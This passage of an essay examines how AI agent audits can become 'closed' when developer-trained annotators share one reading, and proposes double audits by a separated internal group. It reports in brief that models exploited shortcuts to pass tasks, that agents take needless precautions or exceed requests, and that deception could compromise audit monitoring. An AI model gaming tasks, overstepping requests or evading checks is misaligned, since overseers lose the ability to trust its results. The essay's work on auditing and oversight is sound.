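A third annotator who learned the codebook from the team that built the agent is likely to share any misreading the first two picked up from that team. Agreement among the three may then mainly show how well the team taught its own view of the unclear cases.

### A working definition of closure

As a working definition, an evaluation is closed when the people who built the system or its criteria also settle every doubtful label, so that no outside reading can contradict them. The nearest published uses of the word concern other things. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, calls a specification of human values closed once it stops updating from the process it governs. One form of this, oversight closure, concerns supervision rather than labelling and occurs when people stop monitoring and correcting an AI system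 or do so only as a formality. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, mentions work by Williams on "epistemic closure", in which a research community's blind spots hide certain ideas from it. An audit team can have similar blind spots.

Closure is easy to confuse with fraud, random error and lack of expertise, which need different remedies.

| Problem | Example in the airline audit | Effect on agreement | Would another annotator from the same team help? |
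|---|---|---|---|
| Closure | Everyone has learned that a skipped check doesn't count if the outcome is right | Raises it | No |
| Fraud | An annotator sees a violation and records "no violation" | Lowers it, unless the annotators collude | Yes, if the newcomer is honest |
| Random error | A tired annotator overlooks the purchase date | Lowers it | Yes |
| Lack of expertise | An annotator cannot interpret the tool's log | Usually lowers it, unless everyone makes the same mistake | Only if the newcomer understands the log |

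An audit can be closed without bad faith or ignorance. An annotator in a closed audit can sincerely swear that every label is correct, and the people who built an agent may understand it better than anyone else. Fraud is also a concern, because companies have strong incentives to game audits and influence how others report them, as *Audit Cards* (2025) points out.

### The argument for worrying about closure

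The argument has three premises:

1. The developers choose the categories and so decide what can count as a fault.
2. Annotators whom they train learn how they read the unclear cases.
3. The arbitrator comes from the same circle and settles the remaining disputes in the same way.

If all three hold, kappa can rise while the labels move away from what an outsider would call a fault.

Suppose an audit covers 200 runs. In 30 of them the agent plainly breaks the airline's policy. In another 40, which we can call lucky runs, it skips a required check but reaches the right outcome by luck. An outside reader applying the policy would count all 70 as violations. The codebook does not mention skipped checks, so annotators A and B each flag 20 of the lucky runs, and only ten of these are flagged by both. The developers then tell the annotators that a lucky run is not a violation, and both adopt that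 rule.

| | Before the explanation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that both flag | 40 | 30 |
| Runs that only one flags | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that both pass | 140 | 170 |
| Kappa between A and B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Kappa between either annotator and the outside reader | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Violation rate from either annotator's labels | 25% | 15% |

The outside reader's rate is 35% throughout. If the developers had instead explained that a lucky run is a violation, A and B would have flagged all 70 runs and matched the outside reader exactly. Kappa between them would also have been 1.00, so we can't tell from kappa which explanation they heard.

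An arbitrator who shares the developers' view could have a similar effect without any training. This arbitrator would dismiss all 20 disputed flags, making the final rate 20%, while one who shared the outside reader's view would uphold them all, making it 30%. Neither would see the ten lucky runs that A and B had both passed.

### How well the premises hold

Developers often choose the categories, so agreement can be partly a matter of definition. In *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026) audited language models that match up data from different medical studies. They prepared reference labels from the files and expanded the set with fixed rules. A program that shared the labels' derivation matched 95.2% of them, while the best language model matched 87.0%. The researchers warn that part of this gap follows from how they made the labels,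 and that a match shows consistency rather than correctness. Developers have less freedom when someone else has written the rules, since a codebook that contradicted the airline's cancellation policy would be easy to challenge.

There is also evidence that annotators learn their trainer's reading. In *Annotating the Annotators*, Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues (2025) studied how annotators from two companies labelled 22 persuasion techniques in memes, such as loaded language and name-calling. An expert in argumentation relabelled about 100 memes a week and discussed the annotators' mistakes with them. At the company with the longer record, errors were significantly less common over the rest of the project than in the first week, before feedback began. A developer could pass on a mistaken reading in the same way. However, the feedback worked better on wrong labels than on missed techniques,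 so training does not pass on everything.

Discussion can make a shared reading look more certain than it is. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators independently judged about 8,800 actions and claims in 20 trajectories, with a kappa of 0.83. They then discussed every disagreement until all their labels matched, and the researchers used the results to refine the instructions for their automatic evaluation. They went through this procedure three times. Only the 0.83 measures independent agreement, and the refined instructions also passed the annotators' reading on to the automatic evaluator.

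Audits differ most in whether the premise about arbitrators holds. The haematologist in the myeloma study had drafted the questions, and one of Im's two annotators was the study's author, but other teams keep the developers out of the final decisions. The arbitrator's background also matters less when annotators disagree on few labels.

Even if all the premises hold, they show only that labels can drift. The argument predicts that if a team has its own reading, outsiders with the same codebook will agree with one another more than with the team, and their differences from the team will mostly run in one direction. This prediction answers the possible objection that the argument is impossible to refute because it can explain away any amount of agreement.

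### Whether outsiders simply misread the system

Developers can reply that they know the system best. For example, an outsider might take the cancellation tool's success message as proof that the booking qualified, when a developer would know it isn't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly holds that third-party assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it.

A disagreement in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) seems to support the developers. The audit looked for agents that do more than the user has asked. To check the automatic judges, a human annotator labelled a sample of cases without seeing the judges' labels. In the three cases where one judge and the annotator disagreed, the agent had edited a file while answering a question, but had changed only comments, formatted text or a background document.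 The annotator didn't think such edits mattered. The researchers upheld the judge because their rubric covers any editing, creating or deleting of files while answering, and they argued that making an exception the rubric doesn't state would change what the audit measures.

They were right about the rubric. But both sides knew which files the agent had edited and disagreed only over whether a harmless edit is a fault. A user who agrees with the annotator would find the audit's rate too high. The case also shows that developers' criteria can be stricter than an outsider's, so closure does not always make the system look better.

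Developers therefore have an advantage on questions of fact, such as what a tool does or whether a log is complete. They can put that knowledge in the packets for every annotator to read. It gives them no special authority over what a customer or a regulator should regard as a fault. They may also be lenient judges of their own work. The NTIA warns in *independent evaluations*, part of a US government report, that organisations evaluating themselves may be more forgiving than outsiders. It adds that pressure to accept outside scrutiny may discourage firms from examining themselves rigorously, so replacing internal review with external review could have a drawback too.

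Outsiders can also share a mistaken reading of their own, especially if they come from the same profession. When outsiders and developers disagree, the auditor knows that the label depends on who assigns it, but still has to work out who is right.

### The provenance audit

In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had outsiders relabel part of an agent audit. The audit tested whether agents act on information from sources with no authority over the decision. In their example, a user asks an email agent to send a contract to Alice. A trusted directory gives her address, but an old memory and an unverified note name other recipients.

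The audit labels each piece of information separately for the choice of tool and for each value the agent passes to it. Information is "valid" if it comes from an authorised source and supports the correct choice, and "invalid" if it comes from an unauthorised source and suggests a competing choice. Most other information is "neutral", and a fourth label excludes ambiguous material. These definitions already involve a judgement. An unverified note that happened to give Alice's correct address would count as neutral, although an outsider might think the agent should never rely on it.

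Liao and colleagues assigned all 10,800 labels themselves and do not count agreement within their own team as evidence of reliability. They relied instead on three outside annotators with PhD-level training, who relabelled 300 packets, each containing one decision and eight pieces of information. The annotators had the annotation guide but did not see the original labels, the models' results or one another's answers. Fleiss' kappa among them was 0.608, and their consensus matched 78.9% of the original labels.

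The match rate is hard to interpret alone because the outsiders also disagreed among themselves. The published shares of unanimous labels imply how often two outsiders agreed on average, and the match rate can be compared with that figure.

| Source of the tasks | Two outsiders agree | Outsiders' consensus matches the original labels |
|---|---|---|
| Written by Liao and colleagues | 76% | 84% |
| Adapted from tau2-bench | 79% | 75% |
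| Adapted from BFCL, a test of function calls | 81% | 73% |
| All | 78% | 79% |

Overall, the outsiders' consensus agreed with the original labels about as well as two outsiders agreed with each other. On the function-call tasks, however, the outsiders agreed best with one another and least with Liao and colleagues. One would expect this if the team had its own reading of those tasks, but the outsiders may instead have shared a misunderstanding. The gap between the two levels of agreement is probably somewhat larger than it looks, because a consensus is steadier than one person's labels and another outsider would usually match it more often.

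The outsiders used the team's guide, so this check tested how the team applied its categories, not the categories themselves. Liao and colleagues also settled the labels on which all three outsiders differed, but these were only six of 2,400.

A secondary analysis of how pieces of information combine to influence a model gave the same overall pattern with the outsiders' labels, even though 21.1% of the labels changed. A more prominent result was that in 2.4% of comparisons, a model chose correctly with full information, wrongly after losing one valid item, and correctly again once the invalid items were also removed. The outsiders' labels did not test this result, because Liao and colleagues had built the prompts for that experiment from their own labels.

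### The climate-policy audit

In another audit, new labels from outsiders differed much more from the old ones. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) present ARGUS, a system that uses a language model to check whether a paper estimating a policy's effect reports enough evidence for its assumptions. They designed it for climate policy but tested it on general economics papers. For five of these papers, they needed human ratings of low, medium or high risk on 11 points each, or 55 ratings in all.

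An earlier version of the study described two annotators and an adjudication round, but no record of that work survives. The first author recalls that two people produced the labels with help from a language model. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced those labels. Two people who had not helped build ARGUS rated the papers independently, without AI tools or access to ARGUS's output. They gave the same risk rating on 45 of the 54 points that both rated, with a kappa of 0.56, and settled their differences without the first author.

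The old and new labels matched on only 31 of the 55 points, with a kappa of 0.23. On 23 of the other 24, the old label was less severe. Random error would rarely produce such a one-sided result. But this doesn't show that closure was the cause, because the old labels also came from different people, with help from a model and under an undocumented procedure, and the new annotators were not specialists in the method.

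ARGUS was too severe on 28 of the 33 points it rated when judged by the old labels, and on 25 when judged by the new ones. The change in labels affected a proposed correction much more. Zhang and colleagues had used the same five papers and the old labels to write a rule that made ARGUS less severe. The rule raised exact agreement from 12% to 36% with the old labels and from 24% to 76% with the new ones. They attribute the larger gain to the 46 "medium" ratings among the new labels. A system that always answered "medium" would have matched the new labels on 26 of the 33 points, one more than the corrected ARGUS.

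Labels made with a model's help need care when the same model is later tested. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited 161 formal specifications for computer-checked code, using reference labels derived from Claude's runs. It therefore treats Claude's agreement with the labels as evidence of how stable those runs are, not as independent support. GPT-5.4 and Kimi did not contribute to the labels, but they used the same prompts and checking tools as Claude, so they were only partly independent.

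### An in-group check of safety research

Navaie proposes ECAISA, a code of eight principles for AI safety research, and uses it to score eight influential papers. A second coder independently scored three of the papers on every principle. The two coders agreed on 83% of these 24 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Navaie calls this an in-group reliability check rather than an external audit, because the author's team did all the scoring. Navaie plans to have outsiders score a larger sample.

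The 0.79 shows that a second person could apply the rubric in much the same way, although the estimate is imprecise because it comes from 24 scores on three papers. It can't show whether researchers sceptical of the code would interpret "independent verification" or "partial" compliance as its supporters do.

Outside checks may be rare in this field. In a separate pilot, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external team's attempt to make the system fail. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could still be as high as 28%. Only one person coded the pilot, so the result also needs independent confirmation.

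### When an expert rejects what coders agree on

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement among trained coders matched an independent expert's judgement. Three people and five language models used a 72-category codebook to label 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The human coders had completed three rounds of practice and discussion and had written the definitions that the models received.

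A message could have several labels, so Liu and colleagues measured agreement by dividing the number of labels two coders shared by the number either used. The average was 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. An auditor who took the human labels as the standard would have concluded that the models did worse.

An education researcher with teaching experience, who had not taken part in the coding, then compared 855 pairs of label sets without knowing who had produced them. In the 515 human-model comparisons where the researcher had a preference, they chose the human set 265 times and the model's set 250 times. They preferred the human labels to those of the two weakest models significantly more often than not.

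People can share a questionable reading of a category. The human coders agreed fairly well (0.50) on when a message concerned planning an entire lesson. But when a human and a model disagreed over this label, the expert endorsed 56% of the models' labels and 32% of the humans'. Liu and colleagues conclude that the humans had learned to use the label too sparingly. The expert favored the humans on "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' different levels, endorsing 86% of the disputed human labels and 27% of the models'.

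These results depend on one expert, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another might have sided with the coders. The figures for single categories are based on few cases, typically about 18. The results show that coders can agree with each other and still disagree with an expert, but not how often this happens. The coders had not built the AI platform's models, so the study is evidence about shared readings in general, not about loyalty to a developer.

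Bassi and colleagues examined the same question over time. For each session, they measured how well the annotators agreed with one another and how well their labels matched the expert's. The correlations between the two were low and not statistically significant, so sessions with high agreement were not reliably more accurate. However, the main analysis covered only about 13 weekly sessions, which is too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

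The same study gives a reason to trust some internal discussions. After labelling a meme separately, the annotators discussed it with a colleague and agreed on joint labels. Kappa with the expert's labels ranged from 0.46 to 0.61 for the joint labels, compared with 0.13 to 0.38 for individual annotators, so discussion evidently brought the labels closer to the expert's reading. But the expert had also been teaching the annotators every week, so a second expert who wasn't involved in the training would have provided a stronger test.

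### Allegiance and unblinded judgement

Other fields have measured how much experts' judgments depend on who hired them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group tended to give higher risk scores. At the largest gap, 0.85 standard deviations, the average prosecution expert would give a higher score than about 80% of defence experts.

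The researchers assigned experts to sides at random, so the gap did not come from lawyers choosing sympathetic experts. The gap was larger on a checklist of personality traits, which requires more judgement, than on one based mainly on facts such as age and criminal record. By analogy, loyalty to an employer should affect a label such as "misleading explanation" more than one such as "called the cancellation tool". Two experts on the same side would tend to lean the same way, so comparing them would not reveal the bias. However, salaried annotators may feel less pressure to take a side than experts in a court case, which has declared opponents.

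Medical trials offer evidence from a setting without opposing lawyers. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) combined 21 trials in which both blinded and unblinded assessors judged the outcomes. Assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received exaggerated its benefit by an average of 36%, measured as an odds ratio. The effect varied widely between trials, and the researchers found no clear link with how involved the assessor was in the trial, although 21 trials may be too few to detect one.

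They also noted that the two kinds of assessor could still agree closely, because the bias came from misjudging only a few patients. Suppose annotators compare their company's agent with a competitor's on 100 runs each, and a blinded reader finds 50 failures for both. The company's annotators excuse five failures by their own agent and wrongly find six more by the competitor's. The failure rates become 45% and 56%, a distortion about as large as the average in the medical trials. The annotators still agree with the blinded reader on 189 of the 200 runs, with a kappa of 0.89. Hiding the agents' names would remove this source of bias, but the annotators would still read the criteria as their company had taught them to.

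## An internal audit group separated from the developers

When annotators learned the criteria from an agent's developers, their labels cannot show how someone without that training would judge the same runs. A company can find out with a double audit, in which a second group independently labels the same sample. The members of this group work for the company but did not build the agent or write the codebook, and they do not report to anyone who did.

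### Two groups label the same sample

Each group double-codes every run, calculates its own kappa and has its own arbitrator settle the disputes. An auditor compares the two sets of final labels only after both groups have finished. The kappa from that comparison is the between-group kappa.

Suppose the developers' group and the separated group audit the same 200 trajectories from the airline agent, and the annotators within each group agree well.

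| | Both flag | Only one flags | Both pass | Kappa | Violations after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' group | 18 | 6 | 176 | 0.84 | 20 |
| Separated group | 45 | 12 | 143 | 0.84 | 50 |

Either audit looks reliable when read alone, but one puts the violation rate at 10% and the other at 25%. Their final labels compare as follows:

| | Separated group: violation | Separated group: no violation | Total |
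|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' group: violation | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Developers' group: no violation | 32 | 148 | 180 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The groups agree on 166 runs, or 83%. Chance agreement is 0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.70, so the between-group kappa is (0.83 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.43. Its 95% interval, from about 0.26 to 0.61, lies entirely below the intervals for the two groups' own kappas.

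Careless labelling cannot explain this. Annotators in the same group disagreed with each other on at most 18 runs (6 in one group and 12 in the other), so on at least 16 of the 34 runs where the groups differed, both of the developers' annotators gave one label and both of the separated annotators gave the other.

The direction of the disagreements is even more informative, because in 32 of the 34 cases only the separated group flagged the run. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million samples. Kappa is barely affected by the direction and would have been 0.41 if the disagreements had split evenly, so an auditor should also publish the number of disagreements in each direction.

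Reading the 32 runs may reveal a single cause for most of them. For example, in 25 runs the agent may have skipped a required check and reached the right outcome by luck, which the separated group counts as a violation and the developers do not. If the airline rules that these runs are violations, the developers' rate rises to 22.5%, close to the separated group's 25%. If it rules that they are not, the separated group's rate falls to 12.5%, close to the developers' 10%. Either ruling leaves nine disputed runs, and the between-group kappa rises to 0.88 under the first ruling or 0.78 under the second. However, the violation rate is about twice as high under the first ruling as under the second. The recalculated kappas show how much of the disagreement comes from this one rule, but the groups would need to label fresh runs to measure their agreement under the new rule.

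A double audit takes about twice as many readings as an ordinary one. The developers' group needs 406, including six by its arbitrator, and the full design needs 852. A company could instead have the separated group label a random half of the runs. It would then expect about 17 disagreements, 16 of them in one direction, which is still far too uneven to attribute to chance. The between-group kappa would be less precise, with an interval from about 0.19 to 0.68, and the company could miss a subtler difference between the groups.

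### Reading the three kappas together

The two groups' own kappas and the between-group kappa can combine in several ways.

| Within the groups | Between the groups | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both | High | The groups read the criteria alike, though they may share a mistake | Check a random sample of agreed runs |
| High in both | Low | Each group consistently applies a different reading | Find the rule that divides them |
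| High in one, low in the other | Low | One group lacks training or facts about the system | Correct that, then label new runs |
| Low in both | Low | The codebook does not settle the label | Rewrite it, then label new runs |
| Low in both | High | The two arbitrators decide alike, or the groups have been in contact | Find out who arbitrated and what they had seen |

A low between-group kappa does not show which group is right. The separated group may have caught violations that the developers excuse, or it may have misunderstood the booking system. High agreement is weaker evidence when both groups use the developers' codebook, since they could agree perfectly on every label while the categories leave out an important fault.

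Final labels are steadier than one person's labels, so if the groups read the policy the same way, the between-group kappa should be at least roughly as high as the kappas within them. To compare individual annotators in both cases, an auditor can calculate kappa for the four pairs that combine one annotator from each group. If those pairs agree much less often than the two pairs from the same group, the groups read the policy differently.

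### Who arbitrates between the groups

The final violation rate could be anywhere from 9% to 26%, depending on who settles the 34 disputes. If the developers' arbitrator decides, the separated group becomes an adviser the developers can overrule. If the separated group's arbitrator decides, nobody may correct that group's mistakes about the system. Somebody outside both groups should therefore decide, and the best choice of person depends on the kind of dispute.

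Some disputes are about facts, such as whether the cancellation tool checks the purchase date. Anyone can settle that by running the tool on a test booking, and the developers can say where to look. Disputes about what the policy requires should be settled by the people responsible for the policy, who would have to defend the ruling to customers. If those people report to the executive who wants to launch the agent, the company needs someone else to make the ruling.

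*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for outside audits of leading AI companies. The audited company would have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors but could not unduly influence the conclusions.

When most disputes are about one rule, the arbitrator should decide how to interpret that rule and then apply the interpretation to every affected run. Deciding 25 similar runs one at a time risks giving them different labels. The arbitrator also should not know which group gave which label. If the policy is too vague for a ruling, the company can report both rates and explain the difference.

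### What separation requires

Moving annotators to another department is not enough. Each of the following conditions protects the second set of labels from a particular influence.

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| No part in building the agent or writing the codebook | Annotators defend their own choices or fill gaps in the codebook from memory |
| A separate reporting line | The manager responsible for the launch also decides the annotators' pay |
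| No sight of the first group's labels | Annotators copy those labels or go looking for mistakes in them |
| Power to propose new categories | A fault missing from the codebook stays missing from the results |
| A right to publish disagreement inside the company | The developers circulate the 10% rate and leave out the 25% |

The separated group could spoil the between-group comparison by mixing new categories with the old ones. To avoid this, its annotators can first apply the frozen codebook to every run, then use a separate field to list any faults the codebook does not cover. The between-group kappa uses only the codebook labels.

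The separated group should also help choose the runs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can reach a correct verdict on a company's best-behaved system while missing a riskier one. A double audit has the same weakness. If the developers supply 200 runs from the public version of the agent and none from a version with wider permissions, the two groups can agree on every run and still learn nothing about the second version.

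### Two benchmarks with separate annotators

Two projects from 2026 kept some annotators apart from the people who built the test. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied whether coding agents take needless precautions. In one task, an agent must replace an old expression with a newer Python command. If the project supports only Python versions that have the command, a fallback for older versions is unnecessary. In a paired version, the task includes a note that another tool still copies the code into Python 3.8, so a fallback could make sense.

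Two experts built and validated the tasks. Two others labelled the agents' trajectories without seeing each other's decisions or an AI judge's prediction, then resolved their disagreements through discussion. They applied the builders' criteria, using an answer card for each task that listed the decisive fact, the least work that would complete the task and the precautions that counted as unnecessary. The labelling therefore tested whether other people could apply these criteria, not whether they would have chosen the same ones. The study's kappa of 0.93 compares the AI judge with the annotators' consensus on 200 trajectories, so it does not show how well the two annotators agreed before their discussion.

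Luo and colleagues tested the criteria more directly by asking 20 experienced programmers to rate 800 successful runs without seeing the judge's labels. The programmers would have accepted the output unchanged in 38% of the runs where the judge had found needless precautions, compared with 78% of the other runs. The label evidently identifies something users dislike, though often not enough to reject the work.

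*SHIJIANBENCH* (Gong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a double audit. It tested AI investment advisers on simulated investors, and people rated the conversations to check two AI judges. A primary pair of annotators labelled conversations using a guideline developed through pilot rounds. Two other annotators, who had not helped develop the guideline, then labelled a random sample.

| What the annotators rated | Agreement, primary pair | Agreement, newcomers |
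|---|---|---|
| Investor's statements are logical | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Investor seems realistic | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Adviser follows the rules | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Adviser is accurate | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Adviser personalises the advice | 0.93 | 0.74 |

The primary pair may have developed an unwritten understanding of the personalisation label, which would explain the drop in agreement. To give the top score, an annotator must judge whether at least three facts about the investor actually changed the advice, and two people who work together could learn to judge that alike. But the newcomers' figures were higher for logic and realism, so the study does not show a general loss of agreement outside the original team. The newcomers rated only 30 conversations for those two labels, so chance could have affected the figures.

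The figures are also hard to interpret because Gong and colleagues do not say whether they compared the newcomers with each other or with the primary pair. If with each other, the study measured agreement within each pair but not between the pairs, and the two pairs could have scored the same conversation differently.

### What standards mean by independence

Existing standards support separating reviewers from developers, but they were not written for double-coded labels. Measure 1.3 of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the US standards institute NIST, calls for regular assessments that involve internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, independent assessors, or both. An internal audit group can therefore satisfy this measure.

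IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for system verification and validation, divides independence into three parts. Technical independence means that the reviewers did not develop the system and form their own understanding of it. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and can report their findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence means that the developers do not control their budget. An internal audit group can have full technical independence, but its managerial and financial independence are limited because the same senior executives usually oversee and fund both teams.

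The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for inspection bodies, includes this intermediate position. It distinguishes an independent inspection body (type A) from a separate, identifiable part of an organisation that inspects only for its parent (type B). A separated audit group resembles type B.

US bank regulators have long experience of a similar arrangement, because banks rely on statistical models whose weaknesses the developers may overlook. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, that many accounts of AI governance still cite. The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge" by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence to bring about change. The last requirement explains why a right to publish disagreement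 matters, since a group that finds 32 further violations has little effect if it cannot get anyone to act on them.

The regulators also warn that development and validation groups may have conflicting incentives, but they add that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on the organisational structure. This is a reasonable objection to relying on separation alone, since a separate group that skims transcripts will produce worse labels than a careful colleague of the developers. But senior managers can check a reporting line much more easily than they can judge how carefully somebody read a transcript. A double audit gives them some evidence of both separation and careful reading, because the separated group has to report its own kappa and explain its disagreements.

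The banking guidance is only an analogy for agent audits. It excludes generative and agentic AI, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not set enforceable standards. It also uses "internal audit" for a department that generally checks whether others have validated a model properly, without repeating their work. The group that relabels an agent's runs is therefore more like a bank's validation team than its internal auditors.

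### Why keep the group inside the company

An internal audit group can usually access more data and systems than an outside auditor and start sooner. Real customer conversations may contain names, payment details and medical reasons for cancelling a flight, which a company may be unwilling or legally unable to share with outsiders. Internal annotators can open the booking system, ask how a tool works and test the answer. They can also relabel runs after every update to the agent, whereas an outside auditor may first need a contract and secure access.

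Confidentiality is a weaker argument for an internal group than it may seem. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under controlled conditions. Outside annotators could work on company premises or on monitored devices. Secure computing environments may eventually let outsiders test AI systems without either side exposing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried one such arrangement, but only on small systems not in production use.

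An internal group's weaknesses come from what it still shares with the developers. Its members have the same employer, may own stock in it and may want to join the product team. They may also have picked up the same habits. Suppose the agent tells customers that refunds arrive "within days", although most take three weeks, and everyone in the company considers this ordinary sales language. Both groups would pass these runs and the between-group kappa would be high, even though a customer might well call the statement misleading.

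Brundage and colleagues describe two related risks when companies evaluate their own AI. Members of a close-knit team may keep doubts to themselves, and managers may press a safety team to narrow its work or approve a release early. A separate reporting line can reduce pressure from the developers' managers, but not from executives who oversee both groups.

### What outside auditors add

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, define third parties as people external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include a separated group in the same company. Brundage and colleagues require auditors from outside the company who are free of commercial influence. A reader who sees "third-party audit" therefore needs to check who employed the auditors. According to Kim and colleagues, the basic trade-off is between internal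 auditors' conflicts of interest and external auditors' lack of access to important information.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an outside audit can provide. The table summarises their levels.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for weeks and review selected documents | Gaps between documents and practice, or deliberate concealment |
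| 2 | Work for months, interview staff and repeat a sample of internal evaluations | Problems in systems they did not sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Monitor the company for years, with authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Have several teams with no shared dependencies verify the company's activities | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

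Level 2 would fit a double audit well. Outside annotators could label a random sample of the 200 runs from the airline's policy and compare their labels with both groups'. They could also check whether the company had published every disagreement. An outside check would help with the refund statements, which neither internal group had noticed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a level 2 audit covering much of a leading AI company's safety work might cost $1 million or more, but relabelling a few dozen runs would cost far less.

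Outside auditors can also have conflicts of interest, especially when the company they audit pays them and can choose a different auditor next time. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving between audit and industry jobs. At level 3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay them.

Human judgement about runs can change the result of an outside evaluation considerably. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, an independent evaluator. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts. OpenAI recommends that evaluators explain which successes they disqualified,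 why, and how much the result depends on that judgement.

These recommendations would help a reader question the labels, but they omit double coding and any measure of agreement between reviewers. A second reviewer who accepted some of the disqualified runs would have produced an estimate above six hours. OpenAI also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misaligned behaviour, where labels such as "deceptive" would need the most judgement. Since OpenAI is advising evaluators on how to test its own models, its guidance does not replace criteria that the evaluators choose themselves, a freedom Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have.

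Outside evaluators sometimes have access to non-public information. METR and Apollo Research have used records of the models' reasoning in evaluations for OpenAI since GPT-5. But Brundage and colleagues point out that developers typically grant this access under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

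### Whether separation improves the labels

No study seems to have directly tested whether taking annotators out of the developers' reporting line makes audit labels more accurate. *ParanoiaEval* and *SHIJIANBENCH* used separate annotators but did not compare their labels with both a trusted answer and the builders' labels. The standards reflect professional experience with conflicts of interest, not experiments on labelling.

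The evidence from the ARGUS relabelling, the forensic experts and the medical trials is only suggestive, because none of it compares two departments of one company. The medical trials tested blinding, so the evidence is better for hiding which agent produced a run than for changing who manages the annotators.

A company could run the missing experiment itself by training a pool of annotators on the same codebook and randomly assigning half to the developers' team, with the developers' briefings and managers, and half to a separate group. Both halves would label the same runs, including some in which researchers had planted violations and some they had built to be harmless. To show that separation helps, the separate group would have to catch more of the planted violations and clear the harmless runs at least as often as the developers' annotators, because it could catch more violations simply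 by flagging more runs.
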